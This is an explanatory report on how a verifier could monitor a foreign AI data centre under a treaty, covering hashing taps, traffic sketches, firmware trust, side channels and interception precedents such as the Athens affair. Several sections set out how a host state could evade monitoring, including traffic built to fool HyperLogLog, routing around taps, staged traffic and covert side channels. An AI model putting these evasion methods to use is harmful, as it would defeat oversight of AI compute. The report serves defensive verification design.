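1. The tap hashes an item, such as a connection's addresses and port numbers, into a string of bits.
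2. The first 14 bits select one of 16,384 small counters, called registers. If they are 00000000000101, for example, they select register 5.
3. The tap finds the first 1 in the remaining bits. If these begin 0001, it is in position 4. The tap stores this number if it is larger than the one already in the register.
4. The verifier combines the registers into an estimate.

With m registers containing the values M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>m</sub>, the estimate is

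0.72 × m² / (2<sup>−M<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + 2<sup>−M<sub>m</sub></sup>)

The typical error with m registers is 1.04/√m, or 0.8% for 16,384 registers. At 6 bits each, they take up 12 kB. Small counts need a correction to the formula.

### Treaty questions that a sketch can answer

Count-Min could show how much data two racks exchanged, and therefore whether a job spread beyond its declared machines. HyperLogLog could show how many machines communicated. If the host state declared a job on 1,000 accelerators but HyperLogLog estimated 4,000 active addresses, the state would have to explain the difference.

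Both kinds of sketch suit networks with packet spraying. If every tap uses the same hash functions, the verifier can add the Count-Min tables together, or take the larger value of each HyperLogLog register, so that a connection whose packets cross many switches still counts as one.

But Count-Min doesn't store the addresses, so the verifier has to know which pairs to ask about. It is also a poor way to enforce a strict bandwidth cap. On a leaf switch with 25.6 Tb/s of traffic, an error of 0.01% is about 2.6 Gb/s, or 2,600 times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggested between pods. An ordinary byte counter at the pod's boundary would be simpler and more accurate.

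### Traffic designed to mislead a sketch

The error figures apply only if nobody has chosen the traffic to exploit the hash functions, which a host state could do. *Security of HyperLogLog (HLL) Cardinality Estimation* (2020) notes that an attacker may know the hash functions if the sketch uses common software with default settings, and shows how to build a large set of connections that hardly raises the estimate.

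This can be easy. For about half of all port numbers, the first bit after the register number is 1. If the host state uses only those ports, every register stays at 1 or below, so the estimate never rises above about 23,600, even for a million connections.

Attackers can also push the estimate as high as they like with a few thousand chosen items, according to *HyperLogLog (HLL) Security* (2020). Paterson and Raynal (2021), in *HyperLogLog*, call the sketch "exponentially bad" under attack.

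Count-Min can't understate a volume, so a host state can't use it to hide a busy pair of machines. But the state could inflate the counts of innocent pairs until the verifier had too many false alarms to investigate. *Compact Frequency Estimators in Adversarial Environments* (Markelon, Filić and Shrimpton, 2023) proposes a sketch called Count-Keeper that is harder to attack and can flag suspicious estimates.

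The standard defence is to add a secret key to the hash function so the attacker can't calculate which register or counter an item will use. This fails if the attacker can see the estimates. The first HyperLogLog study also describes an attacker who doesn't know the hash functions but can add items, check the estimate and keep the items that leave it unchanged. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) shows that a sketch of size k can be broken with roughly k² queries, each chosen using the answers to earlier ones.

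*On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) tests a similar attack on CountSketch, a relative of Count-Min that adds and subtracts. In its simulations, the false signal grew as large as the sketch's normal noise after about five rounds of queries per row, or 35 rounds for seven rows.

A secret key also conflicts with the host state's need to check everything that the verifier's device sends out. One solution would be to use a new key every hour. The device would commit to the key at the start of the hour and reveal it at the end, when it was no longer useful for an attack. The host state could then recompute the sketch from its own log of connections and packet lengths. But the verifier could no longer combine HyperLogLog registers from different hours, so it couldn't count the distinct machines active over a whole day.

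Sketches reveal less than samples do, but they aren't fully private. Ted, who writes a privacy blog, proved that no sketch for counting distinct items can be both private and accurate. Anyone with a HyperLogLog sketch and its key can add a suspected address, and if a register changes, that address wasn't in the traffic. Host states may not mind this for accelerators' addresses, but they might for customers' addresses at the edge.

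### The methods compared

The table applies each method to one day of storage traffic at 3 Tb/s, or 32 PB, and assumes that the taps save and restart the sketches every hour. The sketch errors assume that nobody has designed the traffic to distort the results.

| Method | Reduction | Secrets revealed | Later auditability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of 1 MB blocks | 31,000 times, to 1 TB | Repeated blocks and files the verifier already has | Any block whose original the host state keeps or can reproduce | Practically none if the hash matches; one wrong bit makes an honest block fail |
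| Random sample of 0.01%, kept in full | 10,000 times, to 3.2 TB | The sampled content, unless it stays in a secure environment | Only the sampled traffic | Misses a violation with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> |
| Count-Min, 27,183 by 7 counters | 890 million times, to 37 MB | Approximate traffic between any two known machines | Only with a separate log of connections | At most 0.01% of total traffic too high, with 99.9% probability |
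| HyperLogLog, 16,384 registers | 110 billion times, to 0.3 MB | Approximate number of machines or connections, and clues about which were absent | Only with a separate log of connections | Typically 0.8%, too high or too low |

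## How a host state could bypass or falsify each capture point

A host state can secretly defeat a capture point in four ways. It can send traffic around the tap, over an undeclared cable, an untapped network or a hidden radio link. It can feed the tap false traffic, for example by replaying the tensors of a permitted job while the accelerators work on something else. It can falsify readings from an instrument it runs, such as a switch or network card. Or it can drop, delay or replace a correct report on its way to the verifier.

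No single defence covers all four. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a report since the tap signed it, but the signature is just as valid on a record of staged traffic, and it can't reveal an extra cable.

Defeating one capture point isn't enough for the host state either. As nacicankaya explains, a secret job needs instructions from outside, has to run without leaving traces on the internal and storage taps, and is useful elsewhere only if its results get out. The worst case for the verifier is a job on a declared model inside one copper-wired rack, because then only its instructions and results cross a tap.

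### The six capture points compared

The published threat analyses deal with taps. There seems to be no similar study of mirror ports, brokers, counters or telemetry controlled by a hostile state, so most entries below are inferences from how the equipment works.

| Capture point | Who controls configuration and firmware | What the host state could change without touching hardware | What would reveal it |
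|---|---|---|---|
| Passive tap | The splitter has neither; the verifier controls the receiver behind it | Which links carry the traffic, and what the traffic contains | Cable inspection, reruns of sampled work, power use that the traffic doesn't explain |
| Mirror port | The host state, with firmware from the switch maker | Which ports and packets the switch copies, and where the copies go | Missing test packets, or a tap on the same link with a different total |
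| Packet broker | Whichever side installs it | If the host state runs it, the rules for filtering, trimming and removing duplicates | Test packets, or a comparison of its input with its output |
| Network-card counter | The host state, with firmware from the card maker | The readings, or the software that passes them on | A tap's own packet count on the same link |
| In-band telemetry | The host state, with firmware from the switch maker | Which packets the switches measure, and the values they write | Taps at two points that show a different route or delay |
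| Clock | Each side, if both keep their own; otherwise whoever supplies the time signal | A time signal that it supplies to the verifier's equipment | The verifier's own clock, or packets that seem to arrive before they left |

The passive tap is the only one of the six capture points with no settings to change, but the host state still decides which traffic to send through it. An administrator could alter the evidence from the mirror port, the counter and telemetry by changing settings from a keyboard, then restore the settings before an inspection.

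The clock is easier to protect. In Cankaya's design, each side records when the hashes arrive, so neither relies on the other's clock. But a host state that could delay the hashes could still make an event look later than it was. The verifier would need to know the normal delay and investigate any longer delay as a fault.

### Trust in switch and network-card firmware

Firmware, the software built into a switch or network card, helps determine what the device counts, copies and reports. Because the host state installs the updates, it could install a version that leaves traffic it wants to hide out of every total, while the device otherwise works normally.

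Manufacturers sign their firmware, and secure boot stops a chip from running software without an approved signature. The signature proves who released the firmware, but this helps only if the verifier trusts the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip maker could collude with a host state from the same country. In an American data centre with NVIDIA switches, for example, a Chinese verifier would depend on an American company's firmware.

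These security features also have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and checking software. Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. A manufacturer can fix some firmware faults with an update, but not faults in the chip itself or in its read-only memory. The analysis by Baker and colleagues covers AI chips and other high-performance chips in the same cluster, but it probably holds for switches and network cards too. Telephone interception systems, which also rely on functions inside switches, have been subverted in the past.

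Cankaya takes the strictest view. He would trust a chip only if the side relying on it made and assembled it at home, and software only if that side wrote it or could prove it correct mathematically. By that standard, evidence from the host state's switches and cards can only support other evidence.

The verifier's own taps also contain chips, because each receiver needs a signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya expects that a secure supply chain for these processors would take years to set up, even for one side. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and others found no single method of checking chip design and manufacture that gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

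FPGAs are a partial answer because the buyer can load the circuits after the chip leaves the factory. nacicankaya points to a network card from the German company Infodas, whose FPGA receives its design in a secure facility. German authorities have approved the card for networks carrying information classified up to NATO SECRET. The card is a good precedent for a device that one side trusts, but it was not designed to satisfy a rival as well.

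### Cables, seals and light levels

Physical inspection is the main defence against traffic that avoids the tap. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables to the verifier's taps and everyone who enters. Inspectors would also check random samples of the splitters, seals and sensors.

Seals can show that somebody opened a device. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests casting the electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. An inspector can then compare the particles' random pattern with an earlier record. This reveals tampering after manufacture but not during it. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state in the near future, so guards and cameras would still have to watch the devices. Cankaya would also have the taps watched on their way from the factory, when somebody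 could swap one for a fake.

Inspectors can also take servers apart. If they always recognise hidden equipment, the formula for random challenges applies here. Inspecting ten randomly chosen racks gives a 65% chance of finding hidden equipment if a tenth of all racks contain it, but only a 10% chance if one in a hundred does. Destroying ten racks would cost $40 million at the $4 million per rack that MIRI assumes.

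Measuring optical power is much cheaper. The verifier could record the power that arrives over each fibre at installation and later check for changes. Based on the earlier figures for splitters and connectors, an extra pair of plugs would reduce the power by about 0.35 dB and an extra 95/5 splitter by about 0.5 dB. A dirty connector can cause as much loss, so a drop is a reason to inspect the cable but doesn't prove tampering. A normal reading doesn't rule out tampering either, since a powered device in the link could restore the light to its expected level.

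Taps at both ends of a fibre could also time the packets. If each clock is accurate to within 10 nanoseconds, the two can disagree by up to 20 nanoseconds. Light travels about four metres through fibre in that time, so a detour that adds more than this should be detectable. Light and timing checks rely on standard physics, but nobody appears to have tested them against a host state trying to evade them.

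### Matching counts and test traffic

The number of packets that leave one end of a link should match the number that arrive at the other, apart from known losses. If the host state controls both counters, a match shows only that the figures are consistent. The comparison becomes useful when one figure comes from a tap, because the host state would then have to make the counts from its card, the switch at the other end and any telemetry agree with a total that it can't edit. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out staged traffic or a cable that none of the counters cover.

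The verifier can check whether an instrument reports what passes through it by sending test packets with known contents and looking for them in the mirror's copies or the broker's output. If a mirror secretly omitted a random tenth of all packets, the chance that 100 test packets would all appear in its copies is about 0.003%.

A careful host state would omit from the capture only the traffic it wanted to hide, so every test packet would still come through. The tests therefore have to look like production traffic and travel between the same machines. The host state would have to cooperate, and it has good reason to refuse because a verifier who can send data to training servers might be able to disrupt them. A passive tap doesn't carry this risk because it can't send anything.

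Filling a cluster's memory with known test data can also expose false traffic indirectly, because hidden work needs memory. Baker and colleagues suggest this method, but it fails if the host state can keep the data on another machine. Cankaya adds a time limit for the server's answers. A server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but needs about 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server, and a nearby probe might detect the difference. He estimates that filling a pod's fast memory would interrupt the pod for tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. As far as he knows, nobody has yet distinguished one server's memory from another's by timing answers over a network.

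### Comparison with power use

Power meters provide evidence that doesn't depend on the network. If a rack draws full power while its taps record little traffic, the host state needs to explain the mismatch.

The difficulty is that power doesn't translate directly into computation. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips can use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and the software. One of their methods uses meters to count how many hours the chips were active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

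hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × fraction of peak achieved)

The unit of 256 accelerators provides 6,144 chip-hours a day. Suppose the verifier assumes that a job runs at 40% of peak speed, and the declared work seems to fill the whole day. If the host state can reach 50%, it can finish that work in four-fifths of the time and use the other 1,229 chip-hours secretly. If the verifier assumes 50% to be cautious, an honest operator who reaches only 40% will have 1,229 chip-hours that it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators improve their efficiency, possibly in return for payment, since the operators would save money.

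A host state could also inflate the declared work, for instance by claiming the same job twice or by padding a program with calculations that it never runs. Baker and colleagues propose looking for duplicate jobs and examining the code, but they consider padding harder to catch.

Another of their methods compares power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. They don't know whether a host state could run a job in fewer chip-hours and still produce the same pattern. This method is therefore better at exposing a large hidden job than a small one.

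### Protecting the tap's report

If the host state replaced a hash in transit, the splitters on the tap's own output would reveal the change, and cutting the line would leave an obvious gap. Cankaya concludes that the host state would have to both disable the verifier's equipment and forge hashes that match data it could produce in a later challenge.

The splitters and the re-timing stage also protect the host state from a dishonest verifier. nacicankaya also proposes putting the hashes in a fixed order, so that the order can't carry a secret.

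This defence covers only what happens after the traffic reaches the tap. If the host state feeds a tap false traffic, both sides will see correct hashes of that traffic. The same holds for sketches, which a host state can also distort through its choice of traffic.

### MIRI's study of side channels

Data could also leave a rack without using a network cable, through a side channel, which is any physical effect that can carry a signal, such as radio waves or vibration. The MIRI study of May 2026 examines whether a verifier could restrict such channels cheaply in a data centre that the host state owns. It assumes that the host state may have hidden transmitters inside its servers. The study is a three-week survey of published work and did not include a prototype. It comes from the institute where Cankaya works, so it isn't an independent check on his design.

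| Channel | Rates that MIRI cites or estimates | Main retrofits |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 300 kb/s at close range, 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jammers, receivers |
| Hidden fibre, or extra signals in a declared one | Megabits per second | Inspection, or verifier-controlled transceivers at the boundary |
| Sound in air | 800 kb/s at 0.7 metres | Metal enclosure, sound sensors |
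| Vibration in solids | 17 Mb/s through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps and vibration-damping mounts |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 Mb/s through layers of steel and water | A tank in which the water falls through air |
| Power cables | Several Mb/s | Filters and jamming |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s | Grounding the water |
| People with access | No fixed limit | Guards, cameras and searches |

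MIRI leaves out heat and magnetism because they carry data too slowly to matter. One magnetic signal carried 40 bits per second through a metal cage.

nacicankaya had already judged side channels a negligible risk with basic defences in place, on the basis of a radio attack that reached about 1 kb/s at three metres. MIRI's faster examples show why the defences can't be an afterthought.

The study doesn't try to block every signal. It relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data:

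C = B × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency range, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. To limit 1 GHz of radio spectrum to 1 kb/s, the signal has to be about 62 dB (1.4 million times) weaker than the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal and raise the noise with a jammer, so neither measure has to provide the full 62 dB. Because the verifier knows the jamming signal, its own receiver can subtract it and check for transmissions the jamming would otherwise hide.

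Power cables need jamming as well as filters, because commercial filters let some low frequencies through. MIRI calculates that the 64 filtered cables of an eight-rack unit could still carry between 640 kb/s and 4.3 Mb/s in total. Jamming should cut that to tens of bits per second per cable.

The parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' price. The range is wide because manufacturers make most of these filters to order, and MIRI couldn't establish what mass production would cost. The estimate excludes guards, inspections and the strictest defence against misused fibre, which puts the verifier's transceivers on every link out of the enclosure. A unit that answers users needs only a handful of these transceivers, but one used for training needs hundreds, at a few per cent of the servers' cost.

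### How much would still leak

MIRI aims to limit the remaining leak to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kb/s, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to smuggle out. Pods could not train together over a connection that slow.

Text is much more compact. At nacicankaya's 16 to 32 bits per token, 5 kb/s could carry about 160 to 310 tokens a second. MIRI says its limit applies to racks or pods, and a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 174 units of eight racks. If every unit leaked 5 kb/s and all of it left the building, the total of about 870 kb/s could carry 0.03 to 0.05% of the site's full text output.

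That calculation is pessimistic because the theorem gives an upper limit that real transmitters don't reach. The calculated leak is also far smaller than the possible leak through model outputs at the edge. But Cankaya and colleagues identify a secret computation with a tiny channel for its results as the main risk that remains once bulk transfers are impossible. A few pages of text could be very valuable if they contained a weapon design or the plan for a cyberattack.

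### Why one detection may be enough

In ordinary computer security, the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success. Cankaya and MIRI argue that verification reverses this. They use a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay if

probability of detection × cost of detection > expected gain

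If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain from a violation, a detection probability of just over 10% would be enough to deter it. Even an independent 1% chance of detection each day would give an 84% chance of detecting a violation that lasted 180 days.

The argument depends on how much a state would lose if it were exposed. A state that already planned to leave the agreement might not mind being exposed, and one that expected a decisive military advantage might accept a high risk. Cankaya leaves open how much hidden work would matter. Without an answer, nobody can say what detection probability an agreement needs.

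MIRI would add to the deterrent by keeping the full sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that a cheater couldn't know what would escape detection. This conflicts with the host state's need to check that the verifier's equipment does only what both sides agreed. Such secrecy may be acceptable for a radio receiver that can only send out an alarm, but it is harder to accept in a tap that handles confidential traffic.

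### Rehearsal on a replica

Cankaya himself makes the best counter-argument, which is that a host state could build a copy of the verification system, practise attacks on it in secret and use only those that worked reliably.

This undermines the 84% in the example above, which assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detection. An attack that the equipment can't detect one day will also go unnoticed the next. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. That helps most when the layers have different weaknesses, since one rehearsal can defeat two devices that share a flaw. This is why he wants processors from separate supply chains.

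Even with a replica, the host state can't predict which records the verifier will pick at random, which rack an inspector will open, or what better software will find in the stored evidence five years later. These unknowns deter a well-prepared state more than another sensor whose design it knows would.

### Telling a fault from an attempt to cheat

A single detection deters cheating only if the verifier can show that the host state cheated. A hash mismatch can result from deliberate deception, a stray particle that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the verifier's software. Cankaya warns that the host state has little to fear if it can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. He cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

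Statistics can help a verifier detect repeated fake failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect 96 hardware failures a day at a site with 200,000 accelerators. If failures were independent, that number would normally vary by about 10 from day to day, so ten fake failures a day would not stand out on any one day. Over 30 days, however, they would add 300 to an expected 2,880, which is more than five times the normal variation of 54. The verifier would know that the failure rate had risen, but the cause could still be a bad batch of parts.

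Cankaya's plan to measure typical faults in advance and increase disclosure step by step would narrow down the cause in many cases. It doesn't settle who decides if the cause is still unclear after the last step, which he describes as partly a political question.

An agreement could avoid part of the problem by treating some failures as violations regardless of intent. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could define refusal as a breach of procedure. It could also count it as a breach if a host state repeatedly failed to produce the data behind its hashes. The verifier would then not have to prove intent. But an honest operator can lose a disk, so the two sides would have to agree on how many losses to allow.

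## What lawful interception and carrier monitoring show

In lawful interception, a telephone or internet company copies a customer's communications for the authorities, usually under a warrant. It is the closest existing practice to the tapping proposed for AI clusters, because carriers have long had to fit copying equipment into busy networks and protect it from misuse. However, a carrier answers to the state that orders the interception, whereas a verifier would have to work inside the network of a state it suspects.

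### From a warrant to a copy

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to be able to isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to the authorities. In Europe, the standards body ETSI publishes specifications for what agencies need and how carriers should hand it over. Baker, Foster and Sharp (2004), in *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*, show how an internet provider can meet such requirements. Their design works like this:

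1. An agency gives the carrier a warrant or court order through a handover interface called HI1.
2. Authorised staff enter the target, the duration and the type of interception into the carrier's administration function. They may first have to translate the identity on the warrant into one the network recognises, such as an IP address.
3. A computer called the mediation device tells an interception point to copy the packets that match a filter. The interception point is typically the router or switch where the customer connects.
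4. The interception point sends the copies to the mediation device. A login server may add related information, such as when the customer connected.
5. The mediation device converts everything to the format the country requires. It sends the related information to the agency through interface HI2 and the content through HI3.

The agency never gets access to the router. CALEA similarly requires a carrier employee to take part in activating any interception on the carrier's switching premises.

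Lawful interception has some of the same difficulties as monitoring an AI cluster. If a customer connects through two routers, the carrier may need an interception point on both. The carrier can hand over encryption keys that it holds, but not keys that its customers exchanged privately. Copying traffic also uses some of the router's capacity, so the carrier has to plan for it.

In this design, each interception has a time limit that the mediation device must keep renewing. If the device breaks down, the copying stops, so no tap outlasts its warrant. A verifier would instead want the copying to continue by default and would treat any interruption as an alarm.

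### Built-in functions and external probes

Baker, Foster and Sharp allow the interception point to be either a function of an existing router or a separate device on the customer's path. A built-in function works much like port mirroring with a filter. It suits a short list of named targets, because staff can start an interception without visiting the site and the router copies only what they need. An external probe receives a copy of the traffic from a splitter or mirror port and filters it itself.

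External probes are better than routers for selecting traffic by message content. In *Declaration of Dr. Brian Reid* (2018), Reid estimates that searching emails inside a router would use about 90% of its capacity, so he thinks the only reasonable method is to copy everything and let a separate system decide what to keep. He based the figure on his knowledge of the chips involved because he knew of no operator that had tried searching this way. The estimate doesn't apply to filtering by address, which takes much less work.

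A verifier who wants to hash every payload is closer to Reid's case than to an ordinary wiretap, and would also need separate equipment.

### AT&T's splitters in San Francisco

Reid wrote his declaration as an expert for customers who were suing the National Security Agency (NSA). The case concerned AT&T's building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. In a statement published by Frontline, the former AT&T technician Mark Klein said that cables ran from a splitter cabinet on the seventh floor to a "secret room" on the sixth. The room contained a Narus traffic analyser, and only AT&T employees with NSA clearance could enter. *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* (2006) announced the partial release of Klein's evidence in an earlier lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which published the announcement.

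InformationWeek's *An Engineer Blows The Whistle On AT&T* reports that Klein saw design documents dated December 2002 to January 2004, some of which included instructions for connecting circuits already in service to the splitters. An AT&T director confirmed that the documents attached to Klein's declaration were genuine. Reid concluded from these documents and Klein's observations that the splitters copied all traffic on the peering links where they were installed. These links connected AT&T to 14 other networks and two internet exchange points.

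This is good evidence that splitters can work on a large commercial network and that technicians can add them to existing circuits. It is weaker evidence that today's links could tolerate the loss of light. AT&T used unpowered 50/50 splitters, which take about 3 dB from the live leg, the entire standard loss budget of a 400G-DR4 link. In the version of his statement that CorpWatch reprinted as *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, Klein also said that the weaker signal caused problems.

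There seems to be no public figure for the traffic at the site. Even if each of the 16 connections had been a single 10 Gb/s link, about the fastest in commercial use at the time, together they could have carried at most 320 Gb/s, counting both directions. That is about half of nacicankaya's 600 Gb/s estimate for the edge of a site with 200,000 accelerators. The scale-out links of one 256-accelerator unit have 640 times the capacity of those 16 connections. The case is therefore a much better precedent for edge taps than for scale-out taps.

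AT&T's choice of location also made the copying easier. A long-distance fibre often carried 12 wavelengths at the time, and Reid says monitoring all of them would normally take 12 devices. Parts of one email could also travel over different fibres. AT&T had already separated the wavelengths at the peering site. But splitters there missed traffic between AT&T customers that stayed inside the company's network, much as taps at a data centre's edge miss traffic between its servers.

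AT&T's documents indicate that it was installing similar equipment in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego. According to EFF's summary of the testimony, there were 15 to 20 sites, and an expert estimated that they probably captured well over half of AT&T's purely domestic traffic.

Much less is certain about what happened to the copies. A federal court later found that Klein could only speculate about who processed the data in the room, and for what purpose, because he had never been involved in running the room. The court also gave little weight to experts who relied heavily on his account. There is also no public figure for how many packets the monitoring equipment missed. Missing packets matter more to a verifier than to an intelligence agency, because a single missing packet can make a verifier's hash check fail, while an agency can still use an incomplete collection of messages.

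### The Athens affair

In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to tap about 100 mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, several other ministers, senior military officers and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair*, using parliamentary depositions and technical records.

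The switches came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Its interception system combined a function in the switch that copied calls with management software in which staff entered warrants. An auditor could compare the two, and any active tap without a matching warrant was suspicious. Vodafone had not bought the management software, but it received the copying function in a general software upgrade in early 2003. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a newspaper report that carriers normally had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for what they needed to activate this function.

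The intruders activated it another way, by installing their own software in three exchanges in August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, and in a fourth in October. The switches could accept changes while running, without a restart. The intruders changed 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code, and investigators later estimated that the added program was equivalent to about 6,500 lines. The program sent a copy of each tapped call to one of 14 "shadow" phones.

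The program also hid itself from Vodafone. It kept the list of tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory and left its own activity out of the list of running programs. If an intruder typed six spaces after certain harmless commands, the switch stopped logging what came next. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the program also falsified the checksums that technicians use to look for altered code.

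The unauthorised software went unnoticed for more than five months. On 24 January 2005 the intruders made a mistake while updating it, and text messages from another carrier stopped arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson examined copies of the switch's memory on other machines and reported the software on 4 March.

The case shows that a switch can copy traffic without its owner's knowledge and give the owner false information about its software. A host state would have an easier job than the intruders did, because it could change its switches openly and would only have to deceive a visiting inspector.

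The intruders could not hide the copied calls once they left the switch. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that analysing call records might have revealed that the shadow phones received calls whenever the tapped phones were in use. They recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software. A splitter on a switch's outgoing links would similarly give a verifier a view of the traffic that is independent of the switch.

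The investigation also went badly. Vodafone removed the program within days, which probably warned the intruders before the police could locate the shadow phones. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days. An upgrade in July 2005 erased access logs from two servers, and Vodafone later destroyed a visitor book under its normal retention policy. Nobody has established who was responsible. For an AI agreement, these failures are a reason to decide in advance which records both sides must preserve as soon as a check fails.

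Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that scapegoating operators encourages them to conceal incidents. An agreement that punished every fault could likewise encourage honest data-centre operators to conceal theirs.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is security companies' name for a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. Its intrusions into American carriers became public in 2024. US officials said the hackers targeted nine companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and stole call records and "telephone audio intercepts", according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The phrase could mean calls the hackers recorded themselves or recordings from the carriers' interception systems. A senior White House official said the group had recorded calls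 by "very senior" political figures, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

The claim that the hackers reached the interception systems has less official support. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. This is consistent with access to interception systems, but the agencies didn't name the systems involved. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* attributes the claim to the FBI and advises carriers to change the passwords for their interception and mediation devices.

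Later official reports have established more about the campaign's scale than about this point. In August 2025, CISA (2025) announced a joint advisory with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, based on investigations in several countries. The advisory described Chinese state-sponsored hackers who sought long-term access to networks worldwide. NSA (2025) linked the activity to several companies based in China, but said it only "partially overlaps" with what the security industry calls Salt Typhoon. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reports that the FBI counted more than 200 American companies among the targets and said the campaign reached 80 countries.

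A congressional investigation published in August 2026 examined possible routes into the networks and found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* (Herald Business) reports that the communications regulator had barred the three from connecting directly to American carriers but never made them remove equipment from other companies' data centres. A rule for AI data centres would similarly have to cover tenants' and suppliers' equipment as well as the operator's.

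### Would the taps become targets?

In 2004, the year of the Athens intrusion, Baker, Foster and Sharp called the mediation server a "prime target for attacks". After the intrusion became public, the cryptographer Matt Blaze argued that interception functions built into networks invite abuse, as Spinellis reports on his blog. The Athens case is firm evidence for this view, and Salt Typhoon supports it if the reports about interception systems are correct.

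An intruder could do less with a hashing tap than with a wiretap. A wiretap's target list changes, so it has to accept commands. It also has to stay secret from the target and most of the carrier's staff, which makes misuse harder to notice. A tap that hashes everything would need no target list, both sides would know where it is, and it would never send out the content. The optical switch in nacicankaya's scale-out design complicates this comparison, because the host state must not learn which link is being recorded.

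The host state's archive of original data and keys would be a more attractive target than the taps. A third country or a criminal group could try to steal the data without accessing a tap, and the host state might have deleted much of that data without the agreement. Cankaya wants the verification system to be at least as secure as the data centre it monitors, and that standard would have to cover the archive too.

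### An operator on the other side

AT&T's technicians cut the fibres, fitted the splitters and kept sending traffic through them. If the company had wanted to deceive the NSA, it could have moved sensitive traffic to other links. The splitters' success is therefore weak evidence of whether a hostile operator could bypass them. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the host state and all its domestic companies work together to cheat. He also assumes that the verifier colludes with its own companies.

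| | Carrier interception | Proposed taps on AI clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires the copying | The carrier's own state | An agreement with a rival state |
| Who runs the capture equipment | Usually the carrier | The verifier, under the host state's scrutiny |
| What it copies | A named person's traffic or, at AT&T, everything on the tapped peering links | Everything at the edge; about 0.01% of scale-out capacity |
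| Who knows about it | As few people as possible | Both sides |
| What the monitoring side receives | The content | Hashes, some headers and agreed results |
| Traffic at one site | Up to 320 Gb/s at AT&T, on the assumption above | About 600 Gb/s or more at the edge; 204.8 Tb/s of scale-out capacity per unit |

CALEA requires a carrier employee to take part in starting a tap, which protects customers because the employee can refuse if there is no court order. In an AI data centre, the same rule would let the suspected party decide when the copying started.

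Enforcement also differs. A carrier that disobeys a warrant faces the courts of its own country, and the Greek authorities could fine Vodafone for its failures. If a host state disconnected a tap, the verifier could only report the breach and leave the response to its own government.
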